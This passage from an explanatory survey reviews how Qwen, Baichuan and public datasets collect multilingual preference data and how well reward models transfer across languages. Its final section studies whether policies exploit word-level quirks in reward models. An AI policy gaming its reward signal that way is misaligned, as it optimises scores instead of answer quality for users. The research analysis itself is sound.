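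Like OpenAI, Alibaba mixed in updates on pretraining text to keep the policy from losing other abilities. Bai and colleagues found that this required much more pretraining data than PPO data. Giving those updates too much weight kept the policy from learning from the reward model, while too little weight did little to preserve its other abilities. The KL penalty alone protected abilities such as common-sense knowledge and reading comprehension, though apparently not code and math. In their account of PPO, they do not report a similar check on individual languages.

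To find out whether people preferred the result, Alibaba collected 300 Chinese instructions covering knowledge, language understanding, creative writing, coding and mathematics. Three annotators ranked the models' answers to each instruction. Bai and colleagues report the rankings as wins, ties and losses against GPT-3.5. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen did significantly better after RLHF than after SFT alone, though it remained behind GPT-4.

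This is good evidence that the preference stage improved the model's Chinese answers, but it doesn't show whether the English or Arabic answers improved too.

Together, the tests suggest that Qwen's reward model was useful in both English and Chinese. It matched human labels on 74% of the pairs in one English set, and training against it improved the policy's answers in Chinese. Training the reward model on pairs in both languages, as the survey describes, would explain this, but so would cross-lingual transfer. A reward model trained on pairs in only one of the languages might still have worked to some extent in the other.

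### Baichuan 2's prompts and answers

Baichuan released Baichuan 2 in 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions. After supervised fine-tuning on more than 100,000 examples, the company built a reward model much as Alibaba did for Qwen.

Baichuan sorted its prompts into a three-tier classification with 6 primary categories, 30 secondary ones and more than 200 tertiary ones. It aimed to cover every type of user need, with enough variety within each category for the reward model to handle new prompts. Yang and colleagues do not mention language as a category.

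All the answers came from Baichuan 2 models of different sizes, some after SFT and some after PPO. Baichuan also tried answers from open-source datasets and other companies' models, but they did not make the reward model more accurate. Yang and colleagues do not give the languages of the borrowed answers or of the test, and the borrowed answers may have failed to help simply because other models write in a different style. If the result did hold generally, it would be a problem for low-resource languages, because borrowed data is often the cheapest to get.

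The reward model used the same loss as InstructGPT. Annotators rated how much better one answer was than the other, and the reward model's accuracy rose steadily with that gap.

| Annotator's judgement | Unsure | Negligibly better | Slightly better | Better | Significantly better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's accuracy (%) | 54.5 | 61.1 | 70.2 | 77.8 | 81.5 |

Meta's helpfulness model showed a similar pattern. Yang and colleagues do not give the share of pairs in each column, so the overall accuracy is unknown. It would be 69% if the pairs were evenly spread across the columns, but could fall to about 60% if most of them were close pairs.

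### PPO and safety training in Baichuan 2

Baichuan trained both chat models with PPO for 350 iterations, lowering β from 0.2 to 0.005 during training. In the same invented example, the penalty would shrink from 1.0 to 0.025. The policy could therefore move much further from the SFT model late in training with little penalty.

Baichuan collected separate data for safety training. Ten experts with internet security experience defined 6 types of attack and more than 100 safety categories, which Baichuan used to produce about 1,000 annotated examples. The experts then guided 50 outside annotators, who attacked an early version of the model and produced 200,000 prompts. Baichuan used these prompts to generate answers at different levels of safety.

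In the reinforcement stage of its safety work, Baichuan first used DPO on a limited amount of annotated data to fix specific weaknesses. It then used PPO with a reward model that combined helpfulness and harmlessness. Yang and colleagues found that harmlessness improved substantially while helpfulness stayed about the same.

An attack prompt becomes preference data only when a person or a model compares two answers to it. Yang and colleagues do not report how many such comparisons Baichuan made for its 200,000 prompts.

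"Baichuan 2: Open Large-scale Language Models" does not specify the languages of its preference data. Its discussion of limitations states that the model's safety was optimized for Chinese and English, and that the model has limitations in other languages and may miss biases that matter outside Chinese culture. This suggests that the safety work involved both languages, but the paper does not state how the preference pairs were divided between them or whether the ordinary helpfulness pairs included any English.

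Baichuan also built a safety test of 70,000 prompts. Its 13-billion-parameter chat model scored 97.5%, and the LLaMA-2-Chat model of the same size scored 92.3%. The sample prompts that Yang and colleagues print are in Chinese, with English translations. If the whole test was in Chinese, LLaMA-2-Chat's weak Chinese may explain part of the difference.

### A multilingual test from before RLHF

Yang and colleagues call Baichuan 2 multilingual and report a translation test to support this. The model translated texts from Flores-101, a collection in 101 languages, from Chinese into English, French, Spanish, Arabic, Russian, Japanese and German, with eight examples in each prompt.

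The 13-billion-parameter model scored 30.61 for translation into English, slightly above GPT-4's 29.94, but only 2.39 for translation into Arabic, where GPT-4 scored 10.76. It averaged 16.09 over the seven languages, up from 13.19 for the previous Baichuan model of the same size.

These scores are for the base model, before SFT or RLHF, so they can't reflect preference data in any language. They also measure translation, which is a different task from giving good advice.

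### Baichuan names its annotators' languages

A year later, Baichuan described its methods in much more detail in *Baichuan Alignment Technical Report* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2024). Its new system labels every prompt by ability, attributes, domain, language, difficulty and constraints. The language label separates Chinese, foreign languages and programming languages, with finer divisions such as Classical Chinese, English, French and Python.

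A classifier built on Baichuan 2 assigned the labels with 90% accuracy. Baichuan could therefore have counted its preference prompts by language, but Lin and colleagues do not publish any such counts.

Baichuan used its prompt labels to filter its preference data, keeping only prompts in Chinese or English because its annotators knew a limited range of languages. For example, it would have labelled a Swahili question about a child's fever as foreign-language and excluded it.

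The remaining prompts went through several steps:

1. Baichuan's three best models sampled five answers to each prompt.
2. A filter removed answers whose wording was too similar.
3. A language model acting as a judge scored the rest. Baichuan discarded prompts where every answer scored highly or the scores were very close.
4. Annotators ranked the answers that were left, and also gave each one an absolute score for helpfulness, fluency and safety.
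5. If every answer to a prompt scored badly, the prompt went to annotators who rewrote the answers.

For some math and reasoning prompts with known solutions, Baichuan used the judge's scores directly and skipped the annotators.

Rewriting supplies a good answer where the models produced only bad ones, so it would be especially valuable in languages the models write poorly. But it needs people who can write good answers in each language, and Baichuan had them only for Chinese and English.

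Most of the annotated data was in Chinese, so Lin and colleagues added open-source datasets "in other languages to enhance the multilingual capabilities". The four they name (hh-rlhf, HelpSteer2, UltraFeedback and SHP) are all essentially English. They therefore gave Baichuan's reward model more English data rather than a wider range of languages.

The decision also contrasts with the 2023 finding that outside answers did not improve the reward model. The two are compatible if the earlier test measured accuracy on pairs like Baichuan's own, since outside data could fail to improve that accuracy and still help with English.

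### Scores that mean the same across prompts

Baichuan also changed the reward model's loss, because the Bradley-Terry loss trains the model only to rank answers, not to measure how good each one is. For example, Lin and colleagues write that the gap in reward between a perfect answer and a bad one may be smaller than the gap between two bad answers, which encourages the policy to learn shortcuts.

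Their solution was to add a term that pulls each score towards the annotators' absolute score:

−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) + α · [(r_chosen − s_chosen)² + (r_rejected − s_rejected)²]

Here r is the reward model's score, s is the annotators' score after rescaling, and α sets the weight of the new term. In an invented example, the model scores two answers 1.2 and 0.4, the annotators' rescaled scores are 0.9 and 0.1, and α is 1. The new term adds 0.18 to the loss. If the model raised both its scores by 5, the Bradley-Terry part would not change, but the new term would rise to about 56.

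Absolute scores could help put Chinese and English answers on the same scale, but some of the open-source data had none. For hh-rlhf and SHP, Baichuan set α to zero, so these English pairs taught the model only which answer was better. The English pairs that Baichuan annotated itself may have been enough to put both languages on the same scale, but Lin and colleagues do not compare reward scores between them.

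Baichuan tried both PPO and GRPO for the final training stage. GRPO scored 3.7 points higher than PPO on one test of instruction following, 1.0 higher on another and 0.5 lower on a third. It also saved nearly half the training resources, so Baichuan chose it.

Lin and colleagues then applied their full method to Meta's pretrained Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. The result scored 74.5 on Arena-Hard, an English test in which a language model judges open-ended answers, while Meta's own chat version scored 46.6. A pipeline with mostly Chinese annotations can therefore produce a strong assistant in English, but we can't conclude that preferences transferred from Chinese, because the reward model also trained on English pairs and Baichuan used its own SFT data.

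### Qwen2.5: translated examples and checked answers

Alibaba's Qwen Team describes later post-training more fully in *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024). The report discusses low-resource languages in the section on SFT, which used more than a million examples. The team used a translation model to convert instructions from high-resource languages into low-resource ones, generated candidate answers, and checked whether each answer matched the meaning of the one in the original language.

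These were example answers to imitate, not preference pairs. The check also favors answers that stay close to the original. A Swahili answer that replaced an American medicine with one sold in Kenya might be more useful to a parent but match the original less closely.

DPO followed SFT and used about 150,000 pairs in mathematics, coding, instruction following and logical reasoning. The SFT model answered new questions, and its answers were checked by methods such as running the code or comparing the result with a known solution. Answers that passed became the chosen responses, and those that failed became the rejected ones. People and automated systems also reviewed the data. Most of these pairs therefore record whether an answer is correct, not which of two acceptable answers a person would prefer.

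The last stage used GRPO, with eight answers per prompt and a reward model trained on a broader range of preferences. The prompts came from open-source data and a more difficult proprietary set. People and automated systems labeled the answer pairs for truthfulness, helpfulness, conciseness, relevance, harmlessness and freedom from bias. None of these criteria directly covers whether an answer sounds natural in its language or matches the language of the question. The Qwen Team does not report the dataset's size or languages.

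During GRPO, the Qwen Team trained first on prompts whose answers received widely varying scores. This order could affect languages that the reward model scores unreliably. If it gave every Swahili answer almost the same score, for example, Swahili prompts would come later in training. If its scores were nearly random, those prompts might come earlier, and the policy would learn from noise. The Qwen Team does not report how the order affected prompts in different languages.

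Alibaba's report shows how well the reward model matched human preferences in Chinese, using a test set the company collected itself. This is the only reward-model accuracy figure for a named language in the Qwen and Baichuan reports described here. The table compares it with two English-language measures from RewardBench and with PPE, which includes votes by chatbot users.

| Accuracy (%) | RewardBench, overall | RewardBench, difficult chats | PPE, human votes | Chinese human preferences |
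|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 92.00 | 87.10 | 59.28 | 50.46 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 94.10 | 85.70 | 64.32 | 59.95 |
| Athene-RM-70B | 88.32 | 70.61 | 66.48 | 61.11 |
| Qwen2.5-RM-72B | 91.59 | 78.73 | 64.80 | 61.27 |

Alibaba's model scored highest in Chinese, but only 0.16 points ahead of Athene-RM-70B, a reward model from another developer. Without knowing the size of the test set, we can't tell whether that lead is more than chance. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward did very well on RewardBench but no better than guessing in Chinese. Language may not fully explain its poor Chinese result, since it also had the lowest accuracy on the PPE votes.

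The Qwen Team found in its own experiments that a higher score on reward-model benchmarks did not reliably lead to a better policy after reinforcement learning. Even high measured accuracy for a reward model in Swahili would therefore not guarantee better Swahili answers.

The team did observe one useful kind of transfer, from short inputs to long ones rather than between languages. Good reward models for very long inputs were scarce, so the team used only short prompts in reinforcement learning. The model's answers to long inputs still matched human preferences significantly better than before.

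### Qwen3: three kinds of reward

Qwen3's pretraining text covers 119 languages and dialects, up from 29 for Qwen2.5. That figure describes what the model read, not what annotators compared. In *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the Qwen Team describes four stages of post-training for the largest models:

1. SFT on long, worked solutions to problems in areas such as math and coding. The team removed solutions that mixed languages inappropriately.
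2. GRPO on 3,995 problems, each with an automatic check of the answer. Over 170 training steps, the largest model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 70.1 to 85.1.
3. More SFT, so that one model could answer either with or without a long chain of reasoning. This data included multilingual tasks, with extra translation exercises to help low-resource languages.
4. Reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of task, including following instructions, using tools and answering open-ended questions.

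Human preferences enter in the last stage, as one of three sources of reward. If the parent's question about fever appeared there with a request for exactly three steps, a rule-based reward could count the steps in any language. A second reward comes from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which compares the policy's answer with a reference answer. A developer could translate an English reference answer into Swahili, but the judging model would still need to understand Swahili.

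The remaining kind is a reward model trained on human preference data, which needs no reference answer. It is best suited to judging whether advice is clear and reassuring. The languages of the human data also matter most for this kind, but the Qwen Team reports neither those languages nor the number of preference pairs.

The Qwen Team trained six smaller Qwen3 models by distillation from the larger models instead of putting them through the four stages. The smaller models first learned to imitate the larger models' answers, then to match their output probabilities. Any human preferences influenced them only through the larger models. The Qwen Team does not report how many of the distillation prompts were in Swahili, which would partly determine how much of the larger models' behavior the smaller ones picked up in that language.

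The team tested Qwen3 in many more languages than the first Qwen, using six multilingual tests that each cover between 8 and 55 languages. On translations of the 2024 mathematics competition into 55 languages, the largest model scored 80.8, compared with 85.7 on the original. But all six tests measure instruction following, knowledge, mathematics or logic, which have right or wrong answers. The main tests of open-ended preference were Arena-Hard, which is in English, and AlignBench, which is in Chinese. The multilingual scores also come from the finished model, so they can't isolate the effect of preference training.

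Alibaba has since extended the Qwen family to images, audio and video. *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) and *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Bai, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describe this work.

### The four original models compared

The later Baichuan report shows that the company eventually trained a reward model on Chinese and English pairs. It can't establish what the 2023 model learned from, because by then Baichuan had changed its prompts, annotation process and use of outside data. The table therefore uses only what the developers disclosed about the original models. The evaluation column covers tests that compared or rated the assistants' written answers, and leaves out exams and translation.

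| Model | Preference pairs | Disclosed languages of the preference data | Algorithm | Language of the evaluation | Does the evidence support the survey's description? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Unknown | No breakdown; most pretraining and alignment data in English | RLHF as in InstructGPT, plus rule-based rewards | Unknown | No. The survey itself only places GPT-4 in a figure |
| LLaMA-2-Chat | 1,418,091 from Meta, plus about 1.5 million public ones | No breakdown; training data mostly English, probably with some safety prompts in other languages | Rejection sampling, then PPO | English | Only in the narrowest sense, through safety prompts |
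| Qwen | Unknown | None | PPO | Chinese | Not established. The reward model worked on English pairs and helped in Chinese, but transfer could explain this |
| Baichuan 2 | Unknown | None; safety work aimed at Chinese and English | PPO, with DPO for some safety training | Sample safety prompts in Chinese; otherwise unknown | Not established. Two languages are plausible, at least for safety |

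## Where does preference data in other languages come from?

The developers of GPT-4, LLaMA-2-Chat, Qwen and Baichuan disclose little about their non-English preference pairs, but several public datasets document how such pairs are made. A developer can translate material from English, ask speakers of the language to compare answers, or have a strong language model judge them. These methods differ in cost and in the mistakes they introduce.

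### Human judgements

Three public datasets contain human judgements in several languages. Volunteers built OpenAssistant (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, *OpenAssistant Conversations*, 2023). NVIDIA paid specialists to annotate the dataset in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). Meta hired annotators in five countries for Community Alignment (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 2025).

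| Dataset | Comparisons | Languages | Share outside English | People involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | Not reported | 35 | 55% of messages | More than 13,500 volunteers |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 40,476 | 14 | 20% of comparisons | More than 6,400 paid annotators |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 | 5 | 66% of comparisons | 3,603 paid annotators |

On OpenAssistant's website, one volunteer wrote a prompt, others replied in the role of the assistant, and others ranked the replies. They earned points and places on a leaderboard instead of money. When the paper appeared, the website was collecting at most two replies to each message. At that rate, the 69,614 assistant messages would give no more than about 35,000 preference pairs across all the languages, though earlier settings differed.

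The website collected three rankings of each set of replies and merged them with a voting rule called Tideman's method. Suppose two volunteers rank three replies A, B, C and another ranks them B, A, C. All three put A and B above C, and two put A above B. The method accepts these preferences from strongest to weakest, skipping any that would contradict those already accepted. The merged ranking is A, B, C, which does not show that one volunteer disagreed. Kilcher and colleagues do not report how often their volunteers agreed.

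How much data OpenAssistant collected in each language depended on who heard about the project. Its *Dataset Card for OASST1* lists 71,956 messages in English and 43,061 in Spanish, together 71% of the total. Kilcher and colleagues attribute the Spanish share to publicity from well-known figures in Spanish-language machine learning. Catalan has 2,260 messages, while Bengali, which has far more speakers, has 82. Slovak has 19, and Swahili and Hindi have none.

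The number of usable comparisons is smaller still, because most conversations in the dataset consist of a single unanswered prompt. The volunteers were also unusual. Of the 270 who answered a survey, 89.1% were male, and the median age was 26.

Kilcher and colleagues trained reward models on the rankings and used PPO to train a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters. Its rating in comparisons judged by a language model rose from 979 after SFT to 1,068 after PPO. Its score on a coding test fell from 0.20 to 0.15, and two other scores hardly changed. Kilcher and colleagues suspect that the reward models did poorly partly because they were trained on answers written by people but used to score answers written by a model. The tests were in English, so we can learn little from them about what the Spanish or Catalan rankings contributed.

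NVIDIA controlled its annotation much more tightly. For the multilingual part of HelpSteer3-Preference, it took prompts in 13 languages from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users had volunteered, so the prompts were real requests rather than translations of English ones. It then collected answers from two different models for each prompt. The company Translated recruited annotators fluent in the relevant language, and at least three of them judged each pair of answers. Of the 8,063 multilingual pairs, about 2,400 are in Chinese and only about 170 in Indonesian.

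The annotators followed long guidelines, some of which affect what a reward model can learn about a language:

- Annotators had to mark down answers in the wrong language. A Japanese answer to a Chinese question lost four points on a five-point clarity scale, but an English answer lost only two, because the guidelines assume that users read English.
- They could use small grammatical errors to choose between two answers that seemed equal, but otherwise had to ignore them. This gives a slightly clumsy answer little disadvantage against a fluent one.
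- They had to skip requests for medical advice. They would have skipped the parent's question about a child's fever in any language.

Wang and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when annotators agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. The weighting counts large disagreements much more heavily than small ones. Kappa was 0.857 for the multilingual pairs and 0.890 for the whole dataset.

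These figures describe the data after cleaning. For each pair, NVIDIA kept only the three judgements closest to one another, and dropped the pair if even those were too far apart. If five annotators rated a pair +2, +2, +1, −1 and −3, only the first three ratings would count. A kappa of 0.857 therefore doesn't mean that Korean speakers nearly always agreed about Korean answers.

A reward model trained only on the multilingual pairs did surprisingly well in English. It scored 82.4% on RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models judge content rather than style, while a model trained on NVIDIA's English pairs scored 79.9%. The multilingual model was less likely to prefer a wrong answer because it was long. When the wrong answer was wordy and the right one concise, the English model's accuracy fell from 84.6% to 59.8%, while the multilingual model's fell from 84.7% to 78.3%.

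The English reward model was nevertheless better to train against. NVIDIA used each reward model to train the same Llama model with RLOO, and the model's score on Arena-Hard rose from 62.4 to 87.0 with the English reward model but only to 69.8 with the multilingual one. Both scores are for English answers, so they don't measure how well either reward model judges Korean.

Meta's Community Alignment dataset has far more comparisons but covers fewer languages: English, French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi. Annotators chose the best of four answers and earned between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. Each choice gives three preference pairs, so the dataset could supply around 700,000.

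Zhang and colleagues focused mainly on which answers annotators could choose from. They surveyed 15,000 people in the same five countries and found that people's preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 language models. When a model wrote four answers independently, on average only 15% of the sets included one that reflected traditional values. If annotators never see such an answer, they can't choose it, and the reward model can't learn that some people would prefer it.

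To remedy this, Meta asked one model to write several answers at once that represented diverse values, which raised the share of sets with a traditional answer to 60%. When answering in English, all 21 models leaned towards secular values and self-expression. They leaned less strongly that way in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some of them shifted towards traditional values. A developer who translates English answers may therefore import their values along with their content.

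NVIDIA discarded pairs on which its annotators disagreed, whereas Meta set out to record disagreement. In Meta's Community Alignment dataset, at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see which questions split opinion. Discarding a pair does no harm if annotators disagree about the boiling point of water, since some of them are wrong, but it removes evidence of a real difference between users if they disagree about whether a condolence message should mention God.

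Zhang and colleagues tested Meta's method of sampling answers on prompts from PRISM, an earlier, almost entirely English dataset. With ordinary sampling, fine-tuned models expressed a chosen set of values hardly more often than the original model. With Meta's method, their win rates rose to around 70–90%. GPT-4o supplied both the preference labels and the final judgements. The experiment supports the sampling method, but it doesn't measure how well a reward model trained on Community Alignment would judge answers in Hindi.

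### Okapi's translated data

Translation makes it possible to cover many more languages without recruiting anyone who speaks them. Lai, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Okapi*, produced preference data in 26 languages, from Russian and Chinese to Telugu and Kannada. Their procedure relied on ChatGPT at almost every step:

1. They took 52,000 English instructions from an existing dataset called Alpaca and generated 106,000 more with a language model.
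2. ChatGPT translated the instructions and their example answers into each of the 26 languages.
3. For each language, they fine-tuned a model on the 52,000 translated Alpaca examples. It then wrote four answers to each of 42,000 other instructions.
4. ChatGPT translated each instruction and its four answers back into English.
5. In the same conversation, ChatGPT ranked the English versions from best to worst for correctness, coherence and naturalness, with no ties allowed.
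6. The rankings served to train a reward model for that language, and PPO used it to train the policy on the remaining 64,000 instructions.

Each ranking yields six pairs, so the method could supply up to 252,000 preference pairs per language. People wrote only the 205 examples used to start generating English instructions, and nobody compared answers. The models received the "human feedback" in the paper's title only indirectly, through ChatGPT's own training.

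Lai and colleagues chose to go through English because ChatGPT performed better in English than in most other languages. They hoped to confine each language's difficulties to the translation step, where they could address them in the wording of the prompt.

They compared the RLHF models with models trained by SFT on all 158,000 translated examples, using multiple-choice tests that ChatGPT had also translated. For the multilingual base model BLOOM, accuracy on science questions averaged 28.4% across the 26 languages after SFT and 30.0% after RLHF. On a test of common sense, it averaged 37.7% after SFT and 39.5% after RLHF. On MMLU, the difference was only 0.3 points.

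The gains were smallest in the seven low-resource languages. Accuracy on the science questions in those languages rose from 24.7% to 25.6%, about the same as guessing. None of the tests required the model to write anything, so they didn't measure whether its Telugu became more fluent or more polite.

Okapi is still in use. *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* (2026) uses its preference comparisons to teach a model to adapt to a new language from as few as 100 examples. It takes 12,000 Okapi samples per language for DPO and 16,000 for reward modelling. Any systematic errors in ChatGPT's rankings from 2023 could therefore still affect new models. Researchers also have other multilingual preference data, including the data Dang and colleagues used to extend preference training to 23 languages.

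### What back-translation hides

Okapi prompts ChatGPT to consider how natural each answer is when ranking, but ChatGPT ranks its own English translations of the answers. Translators usually correct wrong case endings, odd word order and missing particles, so a fluent answer and a broken one may look much the same in English. The original answers remain in the conversation, and ChatGPT might take some account of them, but the prompt directs it to the translations.

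Register, meaning the level of formality, is even harder to preserve. German, Japanese, Hindi and many other languages mark politeness in pronouns or verb forms that have no direct English equivalent. German *du*, for friends and children, and *Sie*, for strangers and officials, both become "you" in English, so the ranking can't reflect whether an answer used the wrong one.

In an invented example, an English-speaking parent asks an assistant to write to a teacher, Ms Weber, because their daughter has a fever. Answer A reads: "Hello Ms Weber, Lena is under the weather and will stay home tomorrow. Can you tell me what she'll miss?" Answer B reads: "Dear Ms Weber, my daughter Lena will be absent tomorrow because of a fever." An English annotator prefers A, which is friendlier and asks about the missed lessons.

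A developer now translates the pair into German and keeps the label. A careless translation of answer A turns "under the weather" into *unter dem Wetter*, which means nothing in German. It also turns "Can you tell me" into *Kannst du mir sagen*, which addresses the teacher as if she were a child or a close friend. Answer B has no idiom and no "you", so the translation doesn't damage it. A German parent would send B, but the dataset still marks A as better.

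Training a reward model on this wrong label would lower the score of the polite answer and raise that of the rude one, even if the model already scored the German B higher.

Okapi ranks answers that the model wrote in the target language, so it does not carry labels over from English this way. But if a model had written the faulty German message itself, back-translation would turn *du* into "you" and could easily turn *unter dem Wetter* back into "under the weather". ChatGPT would then rank a good English message and prefer A, as the English annotator did.

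A strong translation system would usually avoid both mistakes in German. They are more likely in languages the system handles less well, which are also the ones where developers most need translated data. A poor back-translation can also cause the opposite error, by making a good answer look confused.

Even accurate translations often contain translationese, the unnatural features that translation leaves in a text, such as English word order or phrasing. *TaP* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives this as one reason not to rely on translated English datasets. If both answers in every preference pair contain translationese, the reward model gets no examples of natural writing. It may also learn to reward translationese if the better answers are mostly translations and the worse ones are not.

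The problem could reinforce itself in Okapi. Its models were first trained to imitate translated answers. A sentence that follows English patterns also translates easily back into smooth English, so the ranking for naturalness may favor answers that a native speaker would find stilted. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that their data may be noisy and may not match the instructions people would write in each language, and they recommend that future work use data from people.

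### Judgements by AI models

A strong language model can also compare answers directly in the target language. The developer gives it a prompt, two answers and a list of criteria, and the model scores both answers or names the better one. The developer can reuse the same instructions for any language the model reads, and the model at least has access to the politeness and idiom in the original wording.

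Jin and colleagues used this approach to build a large Chinese dataset with a framework called TaP. To avoid taking prompts from existing English collections, they based them on China's official catalogue of undergraduate degrees. GPT-4 wrote 27,715 prompts covering 724 subjects. Jin and colleagues then collected answers to each prompt from 65 models, grouped similar answers together and kept five that differed from one another.

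GPT-4 compared these five answers in pairs and scored them for relevance, correctness, clarity and completeness. Language models often favor an answer because of its position, so GPT-4 judged each pair twice, once in each order, and Jin and colleagues averaged the scores. This produced 261,874 preference pairs. By comparison, Huozi-RLHF, a Chinese dataset that people labeled, has 16,918.

To check GPT-4's labels, three doctoral students who were native speakers of Chinese judged 300 of the pairs. GPT-4 agreed with individual students on 79% to 89% of these pairs, about as often as the students agreed with one another (77% to 80%). This is good evidence for GPT-4's labels in Chinese, which has a great deal of digital text, but it doesn't show how well GPT-4 would label pairs in a language such as Swahili.

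The AI judges agreed with one another much more than the students did. GPT-4 and five open models, from both Chinese and Western developers, reached the same verdict on 90% to 96% of the pairs. They may have applied the criteria more consistently than people do. But they may also share preferences acquired from similar training data, in which case adding more AI judges would not correct the error.

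Reversing the order of the answers corrects only one bias. Wang and colleagues point out that GPT-4 also tends to prefer its own answers and those of models trained to write like it. In TaP, one of the five answers to each prompt always came from GPT-4, so GPT-4 was judging its own answer in four of the ten possible pairs, or about 40% of the comparisons.

The criteria can also introduce a bias. None of TaP's four criteria directly covers naturalness or politeness, so a judge that applied them strictly could prefer the faulty German message to Ms Weber because it asks about the missed lessons and is therefore more complete. A catalogue of university degrees would also produce few prompts like those a worried parent might type.

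*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) raises the broader objection that synthetic data shifts decisions about alignment from the people who contribute data to the judging model and whoever prompts it. A few lines of instructions to an AI judge may determine what counts as a good answer in every language, whereas thousands of people influence this when the annotators are human.

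### Cost and the languages left out

Human comparisons are expensive mainly because each one takes time. If a developer wants 10,000 Swahili pairs and three people each spend five minutes on every pair, the work takes 2,500 hours. At the hourly rates Meta paid for Community Alignment, the wages would be between $70,000 and $225,000, before the cost of finding, training and checking the annotators.

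AI judgements are cheaper but not free. GPT-4 had to judge every pair in both orders, so TaP's 261,874 pairs took more than half a million comparisons. Jin and colleagues found this so costly that they used only open models to answer another 50,929 prompts. Wang and colleagues also note that OpenAI's terms of use can restrict the commercial use of data that GPT-4 has labeled.

None of these datasets contains Swahili. It could in principle have been added through translation or AI judging at little extra cost, but none of Okapi's 26 languages is native to sub-Saharan Africa. A developer could apply either method to Swahili today and then ask Swahili speakers to check a sample of the labels. The check on TaP needed only three people and 300 pairs.

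## Can a reward model trained in one language judge answers in another?

A reward model trained in one language can usually judge answers in another if both languages have plenty of digital text. The main evidence comes from Wu and colleagues, who found that reward models trained in a different language from the policy's improved it about as much as those trained in the same language. The few tests in low-resource languages are less encouraging. Even a reward model that ranks answers well within each language may give higher scores to answers in one language than in another, which a policy could learn to exploit.

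### Foreign reward models in six languages

Wu and colleagues tested summarization and dialogue. The summarization task covered German, English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese, with human ratings from the Seahorse dataset. Each rating marks a single summary as good or bad, so these reward models learned from individual ratings rather than preference pairs. The dialogue task covered English, Spanish and Russian, with rankings from OpenAssistant.

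For each target language, the team started from an SFT model in that language and applied a reward model from each source language in turn, using either PPO or best-of-n with 64 samples. A judge had to choose between the resulting answer and the SFT model's answer to the same input, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement. The judges were GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2-L and, for English and Spanish answers, native or advanced speakers.

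The table shows how PaLM 2-L judged summaries chosen by best-of-n. Each column is a target language, and the native reward models are in bold.

| Win rate (%), by language of the reward model | German | English | Spanish | Russian | Turkish | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | **52.3** | 50.8 | 63.0 | 66.7 | 63.0 | 60.4 |
| English | 56.4 | **55.5** | 66.1 | 70.7 | 67.2 | 63.1 |
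| Spanish | 51.9 | 51.2 | **62.4** | 66.0 | 64.4 | 57.5 |
| Russian | 48.1 | 46.5 | 59.2 | **63.6** | 59.0 | 56.3 |
| Turkish | 53.3 | 52.9 | 62.6 | 66.6 | **60.4** | 59.0 |
| Vietnamese | 46.5 | 48.2 | 60.0 | 65.6 | 62.1 | **58.0** |

The 30 combinations that use a reward model trained in another language average 58.8%, and the six that use one trained in the same language average 58.7%. With GPT-4 as the judge, the averages are 58.4% and 58.6%. Transfer failed in four cases, where Russian or Vietnamese reward models were applied to German or English summaries.

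Human judges also preferred the improved model in every summarization combination they assessed, with win rates from 51.9% to 69.0%. There were only 100 comparisons for each best-of-n combination and 250 for each PPO one, so the margins of error are about 10 and 6 points. Under PPO, for example, the win rate in English was 66.2% with the Vietnamese reward model and 61.4% with the English one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. PaLM 2-L agreed with the human judges on about 65% of summaries, roughly as often as people agree with one another.

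Results for dialogue were more mixed. In English, people preferred the improved answers 71.4% of the time with the Spanish reward model and 67.6% with the English one. In Spanish, they preferred the improved answers only 52.0% of the time with the English reward model and 56.4% with the Spanish one. PPO hardly helped in dialogue with any reward model.

A developer could instead translate the labelled data and train a new reward model in the target language. Wu and colleagues tried this with Google Translate, and the average win rate over the same 30 combinations was 57.5%, slightly below the 58.8% for direct transfer. Direct transfer also takes less work, because one reward model can be used for every target language.

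A reward model trained on German and English ratings together did about as well in all six languages as one trained on English ratings alone. This was only one pair of languages, but it suggests that adding a second well-resourced language to the preference data may help little.

All these results assume that the developer has SFT data in the target language. When Wu and colleagues replaced it with machine translations of source-language data, quality dropped substantially. The main reason was that the model learned the wrong kind of summary, such as how-to instructions where the test called for news. Translation errors were a smaller factor. Most of the loss disappeared when the team used target-language data that had been translated into the source language and back, which adds errors but keeps the original subject matter and style.

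### Why might a foreign reward model do better?

In the table above, the foreign reward model beats the native one in 17 of the 30 combinations. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because a policy has less chance to exploit word-level quirks in a foreign reward model than in a native one.

To test this, they scored texts in all six languages with each summarization reward model, then fitted a regression to predict the scores only from how often each word appeared. If a reward model relies on individual words, the regression should predict its scores well. R², the share of the variation in scores that the regression accounts for, averaged 0.65 when reward models scored their own language and 0.63 when they scored another.

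The difference is in the expected direction but very small. Word counts account for most of the variation in both cases, and some words may be signs of a good summary rather than quirks. The test also can't show whether any policy exploited the words.

Wu and colleagues mention two other signs. First, foreign reward models beat native ones less often when the judge was the target language's own reward model, which would share any native quirks. But a policy trained against that reward model would score well on it with or without quirks. Second, reward models trained on translated data did slightly worse than direct transfer, although both learned from the same ratings. Translation errors could explain that just as well.

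Other results count against the hypothesis. If policies were exploiting native reward models, we might expect those that had moved further from the SFT model to have lower win rates. Wu and colleagues found no clear relationship between win rate and distance from the SFT model, and concluded that they had not observed over-optimization.

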